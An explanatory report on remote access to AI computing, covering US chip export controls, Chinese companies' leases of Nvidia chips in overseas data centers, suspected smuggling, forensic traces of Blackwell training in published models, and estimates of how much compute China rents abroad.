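# Remote access to AI computing: export controls, monitoring and proposals to share access between nations

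## How AI computing is rented, and who rents it

Remote access to AI computing means using chips in someone else's data center over a network. Some of the best-known AI models were developed this way. A developer in one country can rent machines in a second country from a company based in a third, and train a model on them much as it would on its own. Governments care about remote access for two reasons. Since 2022 the United States has limited who may buy the most powerful AI chips, and renting can give people the use of chips they aren't allowed to buy. Countries with few such chips also want dependable access to chips owned by others.

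People in the field call processing capacity "compute". For AI, it comes mostly from graphics processing units (GPUs), sold mainly by the American company Nvidia, and from chips that cloud companies design for themselves, such as Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium. AI uses compute for training and inference. Training creates a model from data by adjusting a very large set of numbers, the model weights, until the model predicts the data well. Inference runs the finished model to answer requests.

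### A training run at a distance

A developer that wants to train a large language model but owns no suitable machines can reserve a cluster, which is a group of thousands of chips connected by a fast internal network. Anyone with a credit card can rent a single chip by the hour, but a cluster of this size normally requires a negotiated contract lasting months or years. When the term begins, the provider hands over login credentials, and the developer's engineers connect from their own offices and install their software.

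Next they move the data in. A collection of 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) takes up about 60 terabytes, at roughly four bytes per token. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection transfers it in about 13 hours.

Then the engineers start the job. The software divides the model and the data among the chips, and each chip works through its share. The chips then exchange results, and the software adjusts the weights slightly. This cycle repeats many thousands of times over weeks or months. Nearly all the traffic stays inside the data center. The engineers send commands to the cluster and receive progress logs, and little else passes between them.

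Chips in a large cluster fail fairly often, so the software regularly saves a checkpoint, which contains a copy of the weights and whatever else it needs to resume. After a failure, the job restarts from the latest checkpoint. When training ends, the developer copies the final weights out. A model with one trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and can be copied in less than half an hour over the same connection. The developer can then wipe the rented machines and run the model on any other adequate hardware.

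A run of this kind uses infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which the provider rents out raw computing, storage and networking, and the customer brings the software. Under platform as a service (PaaS), the customer rents a managed environment and supplies data and a training program, while the provider's systems allocate the machines, restart failed jobs and store the checkpoints. Software as a service (SaaS) is the use of a finished application or model over a network. A chatbot subscription is SaaS, and so, on most readings, is a paid connection through which a company's programs send questions to someone else's model. Some services let a customer adjust an existing model with its own data but keep the resulting weights on the provider's machines, and these could count as either PaaS or SaaS. In practice, an IaaS customer can build a new model and take a copy of it elsewhere, while a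 SaaS customer usually receives only the model's answers.

### Seller, owner, operator, user

Supplying and using AI computing involves four roles. The chip seller supplies the hardware. The chip owner buys it and rents out its computing power. The data center operator runs the facility, including its electricity, cooling and security. The user runs the workload. One company can fill all four roles, as Google largely does when its laboratory Google DeepMind trains a model on TPUs.

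The companies involved in a rental can also be in four different countries. Tan (2026) recounts in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* that the Chinese company Tencent made a $1.2 billion deal in December 2025 with a Japanese cloud provider for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips. The chips' seller is American, their owner Japanese and their user Chinese. If, hypothetically, the Japanese company kept its servers in a Malaysian firm's data center in Malaysia, the chips would go to Malaysia, the rent to Japan and the trained model's weights to China, and no government would have all four companies within its borders.

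Real chains can be longer. Microsoft gets some of its computing from "neoclouds", newer and smaller cloud companies that concentrate on AI, and rents it on to its customers, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the AI industry. Outside investors may own part of a data center that carries a technology company's name. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is deliberately separating the roles under a plan named Anthropic Direct, in which outside partners will provide the real estate, power and day-to-day operation, and Anthropic will lease the computing capacity. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026) reports this plan, citing Fortune's account of Anthropic's share prospectus.

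### Two units for counting chips

Chips differ so much in power that counting them is nearly useless. US export rules instead use total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation (the number of binary digits in each number it handles). Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, performs at most about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800.

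Multiplying by bit length keeps the score steady across levels of precision. At 16 bits, the H100 performs half as many operations as at 8 bits, but each counts for twice as much, so its TPP is the same. Nvidia also advertises an 8-bit figure twice as high, but it assumes a shortcut that skips zeros in the data, which the TPP calculation excludes. Other published conversions agree with the lower figure. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) equates 790 million TPP with roughly 50,000 H100s, or 15,800 each. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that TechCrunch equates 12 million TPP with about 750 H100s or H200s, or about 16,000 each.

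Since October 2023, the main control has covered chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, according to Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023). An H100 has more than three times that. The control also covers chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more if their performance is high enough for their area, which is meant to stop buyers from combining many small chips to match a large one. Under the rules, a cluster's aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPPs of all its covered chips, so a thousand H100s have an aggregate TPP of about 15.8 million.

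Researchers mostly prefer the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI calculates it by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's and multiplying by the number of chips. Google's seventh-generation TPU performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Both this unit and TPP measure peak arithmetic performance but not memory. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but much more memory, which makes it the better chip for many AI workloads.

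### Who trains on rented machines

Developers of frontier models (the most capable of their time) mostly use hardware they do not own. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing that five leading developers used at the end of 2025 for research, training and inference combined. The table shows these estimates alongside the main owners of the chips, also according to Epoch.

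| Developer | Computing in use, December 2025, in H100-equivalents (90% interval) | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19 million) | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55 million) | Google, its parent |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72 million) | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64 million) | Meta, its parent |
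| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million (0.55–0.70 million) | SpaceX, its parent |

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the computing they use, yet by these medians they account for just under half of the five developers' total. Even companies that own large fleets rent more. Meta signed large cloud deals with Google, Oracle and CoreWeave from late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). SpaceX, which absorbed the AI developer xAI, agreed to rent Anthropic its entire Colossus 1 data center in Memphis, around 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of the neighboring Colossus 2.

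Anthropic's contracts are the best documented, because the company is preparing to sell shares to the public and has had to disclose them. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that, under the amended prospectus, Anthropic owes minimum payments of $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. It owes these even if it leaves the capacity idle, but pays only as the providers deliver it. The SpaceX agreements could add up to $120.5 billion through 2029, according to UA.News' summary of the Fortune report. That figure is much less firm than the others because Anthropic can largely cancel the SpaceX arrangement on 90 days' notice, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei’s $518 Billion Bet Gives AI’s Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026), which relies on Reuters' account of an earlier draft.

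These numbers cover inference as well as training, and Anthropic runs its computing as one shared pool. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates that serving paying customers took less than a third of the company's $8.9 billion computing bill in the first half of 2026, and that about two thirds or more went to training, research and internal use. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's split between research and inference was roughly even in 2025. It seems safe to say that both companies do nearly all their training on rented machines, though nobody outside can say how many chips this involves.

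It can also be unclear who counts as the user. When a business calls an OpenAI model through Microsoft's cloud, the model runs on Microsoft's machines, and OpenAI has no operational control over them. Epoch AI leaves this computing out of OpenAI's total and guesses that including it would raise the total by around 25 percent.

### Who owns the machines

A handful of American companies own most AI computing power. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, uses Epoch's data to estimate that cloud providers headquartered in the United States account for about 16 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 through 2025, or 80 percent.

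King's figure of 16 million is probably too high for American clouds. It subtracts sales to China and sales to companies that rent nothing out, but still includes Epoch AI's "Other" category. Epoch AI says this category covers dozens of neoclouds, some of them foreign, as well as computing projects that non-US governments support, enterprises that buy for themselves, and scientific laboratories.

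Epoch AI calculates that the five American "hyperscalers" (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, the companies with the largest data center fleets) held 71 percent of the total at the end of 2025, or about 14 million H100-equivalents. Meta has no cloud business, and without its 2.3 million the other four hold about 12 million, or 60 percent. CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, adds somewhat to that. US-headquartered clouds therefore hold between 60 and 80 percent of the total. Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

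A tally of owners leaves out a good deal that matters for remote access:

- It assigns a rented chip to the cloud company, so it contains no information about the user. Chinese companies' rentals abroad do not appear in the Chinese 5 percent.
- It does not give locations. American cloud companies often build data centers in other countries, and a chip in one of those counts the same as a chip in Virginia.
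- It excludes smuggled chips unless the reader switches them on. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts these at 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents in China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. At the median, smuggling would supply about a third of all the computing in China.
- It follows sales, and chips take weeks or months to go from delivery to operation. If the lag is one quarter, Epoch AI reckons that about 16 million H100-equivalents were running worldwide at the end of 2025. (That this matches King's 16 million is a coincidence.)

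The count also goes out of date quickly. Broadcom, which supplies TPUs, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That is a tenth of the 2022–2025 total.

### What export controls attach to

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the American export controls on chips. Its Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. BIS introduced its broad controls on advanced computing chips on October 7, 2022, and expanded them a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). A company needs a BIS license to send a controlled item abroad, to send it from one foreign country to another (a "reexport"), or to pass it to someone else within a foreign country. BIS may review license applications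 case by case or start from a presumption of denial. In January 2026, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

A shipment may need a license because of the item and its destination, who receives it, or what the recipient will do with it. Rules about use are called end-use controls. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign organizations that need a license for items other buyers may receive freely. It also sorts countries into groups. The most important here is Country Group D:5, the 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

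Until November 2026, an advanced chip needed a license if it was going to any of about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). It also needed one for any destination if the buyer or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau. The headquarters test covers a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore that wants to buy H100s. BIS confirmed this in May 2026 after some confusion in the industry, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau* (2026).

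But the subsidiary could rent chips instead of buying them. An Indonesian company could import the chips without a license and rent them to the subsidiary. Under the law as Tan described it in May 2026, this was legal, as was renting from a data center inside the United States. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes BIS's longstanding advice that a provider of computing capacity ships nothing to the user. Tan adds that BIS could have attached conditions on remote use to its chip export licenses, but historically did not. When one American company sells chips to another for use in the United States, nothing is exported, so there is no export license to attach conditions to.

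The rule that BIS released in November 2026 closes part of this gap by requiring a license for chips that suppliers know will provide large amounts of computing to companies from D:5 countries or Macau. But the license is still required for the shipment or transfer of hardware, while the person who benefits is whoever runs a job on that hardware and copies out the weights.

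## Chinese AI companies training in data centers abroad

Chinese AI companies were renting restricted chips abroad by the middle of 2024. A Wall Street Journal investigation, republished by Mint, describes one such company in unusual detail without naming it. Its engineers first used a Malaysian data center in July 2024. In early March 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to the same site, each with a suitcase containing 15 hard drives. The 60 drives held 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video clips for training a model. The company had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips, which would be about 2,400 chips at the usual eight per server. The engineers later went home with several hundred gigabytes of results, including the model's parameters.

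They flew because they thought sending the data over the internet could take months. On a slow connection of 100 megabits per second, sending 80 terabytes takes 74 days.

American rules allowed the rental, but the company still tried to hide it. It had worked through a Singaporean subsidiary in 2024. When Nvidia and its vendors began to audit the users of their chips more strictly, the data center's operator asked for a Malaysian customer instead. The company then registered a firm in Kuala Lumpur with three Malaysian citizens as directors and an offshore holding company as its parent. The engineers also split the drives among four suitcases to avoid suspicion at Malaysian customs. In May 2025, the US government warned American companies to take steps against customers who use American chips to train Chinese models, but it did not ban the practice.

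INF Tech, a Shanghai startup that develops AI for finance and health, rented newer Nvidia chips in Indonesia. The chips are from the Blackwell generation, which followed Hopper, the H100's generation. By Nvidia's figures, a Blackwell B200 performs about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*, the chips went from Nvidia to Aivres, a Californian server maker, and then to the Indonesian telecommunications company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison. Indosat paid about $100 million for 32 racks of 72 chips each, or 2,304 chips, and had them in place in Jakarta by October 2025. Aivres had reportedly found INF Tech as a customer before Indosat bought the chips.

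Lawyers considered the deal legal, and neither Indosat nor INF Tech was on the Entity List. Inspur, a Chinese company that the US government blacklisted in 2023 over alleged work on military supercomputers, owns a third of the parent company of Aivres, the seller, according to PC Gamer. INF Tech says it does no military research, but critics of such deals say Beijing can compel any Chinese company to cooperate with the state.

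### The large leases

Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, moved more of their training to Southeast Asia after April 2025, when the United States restricted sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China. Techzine, citing the Financial Times, reports that they lease capacity in data centers run by non-Chinese operators. Tan concludes that both companies seem to have relied mainly on such chips to train their most advanced models. Little else is public about Alibaba's leases, but reporters have found out more about those of ByteDance and of Tencent, the owner of WeChat.

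| User | Provider | Place | Chips | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | Datasection (Japan) | Osaka and Sydney | Much of a total of 15,000 Blackwell chips | Provider's AI revenue began in September 2025 |
| ByteDance | Aolani Cloud (Singapore) | Malaysia | About 36,000 B200s | Planned; financing in doubt by November 2026 |
| ByteDance | Nscale (Britain) | Norway | Over 2,000 B200s | In use in 2025 |
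| ByteDance | Oracle (United States) | Malaysia | Not disclosed | In use in November 2026 |
| Tencent | Oracle (United States) | Several sites in Southeast Asia | About 100,000, type not disclosed | Reportedly canceled by November 2026 |
| Tencent | Nscale (Britain) | Indonesia | 6,000 GB300s | Agreed, according to a report of December 2026 |

Most of these figures come from unnamed sources cited by the Financial Times and the Wall Street Journal, and the companies have confirmed few of them. Under the rules in force until November 2026, the tenants did not need a US license to rent.

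Datasection sold data analysis and marketing services until it moved into AI computing. It announced deals for 15,000 Blackwell chips, to be used by "one of the world's largest cloud-service providers," according to Stocktwits' *Nvidia Blackwell Chips Reach China’s Tencent Via Japanese Cloud Service*. The Financial Times identified the customer as Tencent, which Datasection has neither confirmed nor denied. Nearly all its AI revenue, 30.5 billion yen in the year to March 2026, came through an intermediary called NauNau Japan, according to w.media's *Japan’s Datasection bets on dominance with GPU supercluster ambitions* (2026).

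The Financial Times, as quoted by Wccftech, wrote that the customer had access to "a significant portion" of the 15,000 chips for more than $1.2 billion. That portion may be nearly all of them. A 2025 Datasection filing lists a B200 at $3.09 per hour on a three-year contract, according to Tom's Hardware's *Tencent scores 100,000 offshore AI chip deal with Oracle for $7 billion*. At that price, $1.2 billion would rent about 14,800 chips for three years, if every contract has the same terms.

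When the Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that Aolani planned to give ByteDance access to Blackwell chips, Aolani operated about $100 million worth of hardware. The new racks would cost more than $2.5 billion, and Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* notes that it was unclear who would fund them. Aolani had leased H100s to ByteDance since February 2025, and initial payments for the Blackwell chips had reportedly gone through. ByteDance was also considering more than 7,000 B200s in Indonesia.

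ByteDance wanted the Malaysian chips for AI research outside China and for its customers around the world, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*. The company earns about a quarter of its revenue abroad and has AI teams in Singapore, San Jose and Seattle, so it would probably need some overseas computing even without export controls. ByteDance would have needed a license to buy the same chips, but Aolani said that its customers neither own the chips nor have claims over them. Nvidia raised no objection and said that the export rules "by design" allow companies to build clouds outside controlled countries.

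In October 2026, Aolani signed letters of intent for another 500 megawatts of data center capacity in Malaysia, on top of about 80 megawatts already committed, according to Xinhua's *Singapore firm plans for up to 500MW AI data center capacity* (2026). At two kilowatts per chip, the ratio Datasection plans for its Sydney site, 500 megawatts would power about 250,000 chips. A month later, after BIS released its rule on remote access, bankers began reassessing the financing for ByteDance's chips.

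Some of these leases are outside Asia. In Norway, Nscale rented its B200s to Spring (SG), a Singaporean subsidiary of ByteDance that supplied 73 percent of Nscale's revenue in 2025. Nscale's filings for an American share offering did not mention ByteDance directly, and a supporting document described Spring only as a significant customer, according to *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026). Nscale's leases to Chinese customers total about $3 billion, according to a Financial Times report cited in AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026).

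Tencent's lease of 100,000 chips from Oracle was to be much larger, at about $7 billion over five years with about 30 percent due in advance, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Tencent leases 100,000 chips from US tech firm Oracle* (2026). Exame's *Tencent aluga acesso a 100 mil chips da Oracle fora da China* (2026) reports that Tencent planned to train and then run larger versions of its Hunyuan models on the chips. The price is about $1.60 per chip per hour, roughly half what Datasection charged for a B200. Tom's Hardware infers that the chips were more likely from the Hopper generation.

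### Why they rent abroad

Chinese companies rent computing abroad mainly because the chips are better. China's leading laboratories still build their flagship models on Nvidia hardware, especially in the intensive early stage of training, according to a Wall Street Journal article in Hindustan Times. Huawei, the main Chinese alternative, planned to make about 750,000 units of its latest chip in 2026, far fewer than its customers wanted. Switching from Nvidia also means changing software, because most large Chinese technology companies still depend on CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, according to a Business Standard report citing Nikkei Asia. Rented Nvidia chips run their existing code.

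DeepSeek, the developer of some of China's best-known open models, relied less on data centers abroad. According to Techzine, it had built up a large stock of Nvidia chips before the bans and could train in China. It has since been preparing its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei chips.

Renting was also legal when buying was not, which matters a lot to companies with customers and banks around the world. A startup might risk using smuggled servers, but ByteDance would have far more to lose.

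Beijing also discourages the use of foreign chips at home. Tan writes that the Chinese government has required technology companies to adopt more domestic chips and responded coolly when Washington allowed sales of the H200, Nvidia's best Hopper chip. A chip in Malaysia never passes through Chinese customs, so for a time renting avoided both governments' restrictions. The Oracle lease suggests that renting does not always avoid Chinese pressure. Senior officials of Guangdong, Tencent's home province, visited the company and asked it to support Chinese chips, according to The Business Times' *Oracle scraps US$7 billion deal to lease chips to Tencent*.

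### What the arrangement costs

Distance makes training more cumbersome. The company that used the Malaysian data center spent more than eight weeks preparing its data and training program before its engineers left, because it expected large changes to be difficult once the data was out of China. A company with a fast international connection doesn't have to carry its data abroad in suitcases, but it still has to get the data out of the country.

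Chinese law restricts the export of some of that data. Under March 2024 rules on cross-border data flows, a company must pass a government security assessment before sending abroad data that the state classes as important, or the personal information of more than a million people in a year. The threshold for sensitive personal information is 10,000 people. A company can take public web text to Malaysia fairly freely, but if it wants to adjust a model using the conversations of millions of Chinese users, it has a strong reason to do that part in China.

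Renting is also expensive. Datasection paid $272 million for servers with 5,000 B200s, or about $54,000 per chip, while renting one chip for three years at $3.09 an hour comes to about $81,000. The difference is not all profit, because the rent also has to cover the building, electricity, networking and financing. The tenant has no hardware to keep or sell when the lease ends.

Chinese companies that rent data centers abroad also depend on decisions they cannot control. The Financial Times reported in November 2026 that Oracle had canceled Tencent's lease after American officials raised concerns, although no rule then prohibited the deal. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and neither company responded to its questions. Nvidia had just told its cloud customers to sell at least 51 percent of their capacity to non-Chinese companies, according to Infobae's *Oracle canceló un contrato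 de USD 7.000 millones con una firma china* (2026). A cloud company that wants more Nvidia chips has a strong incentive to comply. Oracle remained one of ByteDance's main suppliers in Asia, however, so the pressure on it was selective.

### Where rental meets smuggling: Megaspeed

When a Chinese company lawfully rents chips abroad, the chips stay in a country to which the seller could legally ship them, and the company receives only the results. Smugglers move chips into China without a license. The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* reported in late 2025 that DeepSeek was using several thousand Blackwell chips. According to The Decoder's summary, smugglers had shipped them to China from data centers in Southeast Asia. The Decoder also reports that a senior American official later told Reuters that DeepSeek's Blackwell chips were probably in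 Inner Mongolia but would not say how the company had obtained them. These claims rest on unnamed sources. If they are right, data centers abroad can be used to smuggle chips into China as well as to rent them out.

Megaspeed is a Singaporean company that built data centers in Southeast Asia and stocked them with Nvidia chips. The US Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024 after noticing activity that suggested someone was diverting chips. In May 2025, the department asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed. The next month, Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and American and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed's premises. The Justice Department has since taken the lead in a criminal investigation, according to Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024*. The two departments described their investigation in a joint statement in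 November 2026.

The main allegation, which the Wall Street Journal attributes to people familiar with the situation, is that Megaspeed arranged for billions of dollars' worth of chips to go to China. The joint statement announced no charges against the company. It mentioned 17 defendants in six other chip-smuggling investigations, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. Singapore's police are still investigating but have found no offense, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Nvidia has said that its representatives visited Megaspeed's data centers and that the sites are legitimate, UA.News' *Study finds traces of Blackwell in Chinese AI models* reports.

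The allegation could be true even if Nvidia is right about the sites. Companies that rent to Chinese customers and companies that smuggle for them both start by buying many Nvidia servers for a data center outside China. The paperwork may look the same, and so may the building on the day of an inspection. To rule out smuggling, an inspector has to match the servers in the racks to the sales records and then come back later, because someone could remove and ship a server after the first visit. Finding every chip still there shows only that nobody has diverted the hardware. A Chinese company may have been using it all along, which was legal at the time.

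### Traces of Blackwell in published models

Most evidence about Chinese training comes from leaks and company filings. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit group Unemployment Labs, looked for evidence in the models themselves. On November 12, 2026, he reported that six models from four Chinese developers show signs of having been trained on Blackwell chips. All six are open-weight models, meaning anyone can download their weights.

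His method relies on the random-looking values that software fills a model with before training. A generator produces these values from a number called the seed, and the same seed always gives the same values in the same order. The usual software, PyTorch, divides this work among the chip's processing units, and the number of units determines where each value ends up. Kasanmascheff repeats DePue's simplified example in *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips*. If 48 workers share the job, one of them fills positions 1, 49 and 97, but if 40 share it, the same values end up at positions 1, 41 and 81.

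Hopper chips have 132 such units, the B200 and B300 have 148, and the GB200 and GB300 have 152. Training changes most of a model's starting values, but any weights for symbols that never occur in the training data can stay unchanged. DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seed and layout for ones that reproduced the unchanged values, then checked the matches against weights he had left out of the search.

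DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiniMax-M3 matched the 148-unit layout. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and K3.1-Pro, and Ant Group's Ling-3.1-flash matched the 152-unit layout. DePue also ran ordinary PyTorch on real chips. On a B300, this exactly reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of V4-Flash's weights, but on an H100 it did not reproduce them. The H100 did reproduce the surviving values of DeepSeek-V3, an older model trained on Hopper chips. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models DePue tested whose developers had disclosed their hardware, according to Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise*.

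This is strong evidence that someone created V4-Flash's starting values on a Blackwell chip. The other five models' starting values could instead have come from an AMD chip. DePue reproduced both layouts on an AMD MI300X by activating only 148 or 152 of its 304 units. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained*, there is little reason to set up the chip that way. The MI300X is far above the 4,800 TPP threshold, so the developers would still have used restricted hardware under this explanation.

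The traces cover only the first moments of training, so a developer could create the starting values on one cluster and do the rest of the training on another. They also don't show where a chip was or who owned it, so they are consistent with either a lawful lease in Malaysia or smuggled servers in Inner Mongolia. Fernholz makes this point about offshore data centers in *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China’s most powerful AI models*, and notes that Michael Kratsios, a White House technology adviser, had already cited American intelligence in accusing Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips.

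The latest models that DePue examined from Alibaba, Tencent, Zhipu, Xiaomi and StepFun showed traces of only Hopper chips, according to Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI*. This is a little surprising for Tencent, which leases Blackwell chips in Japan, but the company may have used them for other models or for inference. DePue said that senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had confirmed his results, but he did not name them. As of November 14, days after publication, his public code lacked the data for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3.1-Pro, and no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips.

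DePue's estimates also suggest that modest leases matter more than Tan supposes. Tan argues that INF Tech's 2,300 chips could adjust a frontier model but are orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. DePue estimates that Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro each needed thousands of Blackwell chips for two to three months. He prices some of the clusters at $200 million to $300 million, at about $70,000 per chip, which implies 2,900 to 4,300 chips. INF Tech's lease is a little more than half the size of the largest. DePue's figures cover only the final training run, though, and a developer also needs computing for earlier experiments.

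## Estimates of how much computing China rents

No government or company has published a count of the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Researchers' estimates for 2026 are mostly around one million H100-equivalents, but the true number could easily be half or twice that.

Cloud companies could produce a figure by adding up their own contracts, but King knows of none that shares one with the public or the US government. Aqib Zakaria, who wrote ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* in April 2026, asked the four major American cloud providers how much of their computing serves companies headquartered in China. None would tell him. (ChinaTalk is a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy.)

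Chinese statistics cover machines inside China, so they don't measure how much computing China rents abroad. The capacity of those machines had reached 2,592 exaflops by the end of September 2026, according to 24 Chasa's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (2026). An exaflop is a billion billion operations per second, so this would equal about 2.6 million H100s if the operations are 16-bit and 1.3 million if they are 8-bit.

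Even less is known about what Chinese companies rent inside the United States. Tan (2026) suggests in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment that they probably do rent there but prefer other countries, because the US government can collect intelligence more easily at home. The estimates therefore rest mainly on news reports about Southeast Asia.

### King's upper and lower bounds

To estimate an upper bound, King starts with the 16 million H100-equivalents that cloud providers have, out of roughly 20 million sold through 2025. This count includes foreign providers because Chinese companies can rent from them too.

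King then subtracts the computing that American frontier developers use at these providers, which leaves 11 million. This step includes data centers that opened as late as May 2026, because new chips need three to six months of testing before use. The implied 5 million for the developers looks about right, since Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic together were using about 4.5 million at the end of 2025. Finally, King sorts through the smaller buyers in Epoch's "Other" category and arrives at about 9 million.

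Nine million is roughly the total that all cloud customers worldwide, including Chinese companies, can rent. King thinks Chinese companies probably use close to the lower bound of 670,000, which is based on deals that journalists have reported.

That lower bound is also uncertain. Tencent's lease from Datasection, ByteDance's leases in Malaysia and Norway, and INF Tech's in Indonesia total at most 55,000 Blackwell chips, or about 127,000 H100-equivalents. Most of the 670,000 must come from other sites, and the largest of these have no confirmed chip counts. Reported deals can also fall through, as Tencent's with Oracle did.

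### ChinaTalk's simulation

Zakaria estimated rented computing with a Monte Carlo simulation. He gave each known or suspected Chinese project abroad a range of plausible values, and a program repeatedly picked a random value from each range and added them up. INF Tech's cluster has a narrow range because its chip count is public, while the cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that ByteDance uses through Oracle affects the result most. Zakaria also added ranges for American, European and other Asian data centers, based on tender documents and press reports, and a multiplier for undiscovered rentals. The median was 1,026,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million.

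King cites this result as similar to the lower bound, but the two estimates are not independent. Both researchers relied on much the same reporting, and Zakaria's multiplier is a guess about how much reporters have missed.

A forecast by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centers, suggests a higher number. ChinaTalk reports that before the November 2026 rule, SemiAnalysis expected overseas leasing by China's largest cloud companies to double by 2029, to nearly 4 gigawatts. That implies they were already leasing about 2 gigawatts. At two kilowatts per Blackwell chip, that would power a million chips, or 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Some of this capacity may hold older chips or ordinary servers, and some may not be running yet.

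The difference between leased and running capacity may also explain an oddity in ChinaTalk's own figures. In November 2026, ChinaTalk put China's rented computing at about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. It also estimated that sites with probable Chinese tenants in Johor and in Batam, Indonesia, had added about 0.7 million between January and October. If the 1.2 million includes all of that, Chinese companies were renting only about half a million at the start of the year, less than the bottom of Zakaria's range. Zakaria may have counted chips on order. According to the Carnegie Endowment, much of the computing in Southeast Asia will go to Chinese customers who have reserved it for five to seven years, so they can have much more computing under contract than is installed.

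### One million out of how many?

Zakaria also estimated the rest of China's computing:

| Source | H100-equivalents | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

On these figures, China rents 36 percent of its computing. In October 2026 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated a much lower share, although the amount rented was almost the same. It forecast that China would rent 1 million of its 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026, or 22 percent, according to ServerNews, which summarizes a South China Morning Post report. For 2027 the institute forecast 2.8 million of 8.8 million, or 32 percent. It made both forecasts before the United States restricted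 such rentals. Most of the rented chips are in Southeast Asia, mainly in Malaysia and Singapore, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*.

The two 2026 shares differ because they are based on different totals. Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* reports that the Institute for Progress attributes about a fifth of China's supply to smuggling, which would be about 0.9 million H100-equivalents, twice Zakaria's figure. That leaves about 2.7 million for Chinese-made chips and legal purchases, also twice Zakaria's figure.

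Much of this gap probably reflects growth rather than disagreement. Zakaria counted mostly chips that China had acquired by the end of 2025, while the institute's forecast is for 2026. 80,000 Hours also reports that in 2026 Chinese companies bought, for use in AI, more than a million Nvidia graphics cards that fall just under the export limits. Counting those cards raises the total and lowers the rented share.

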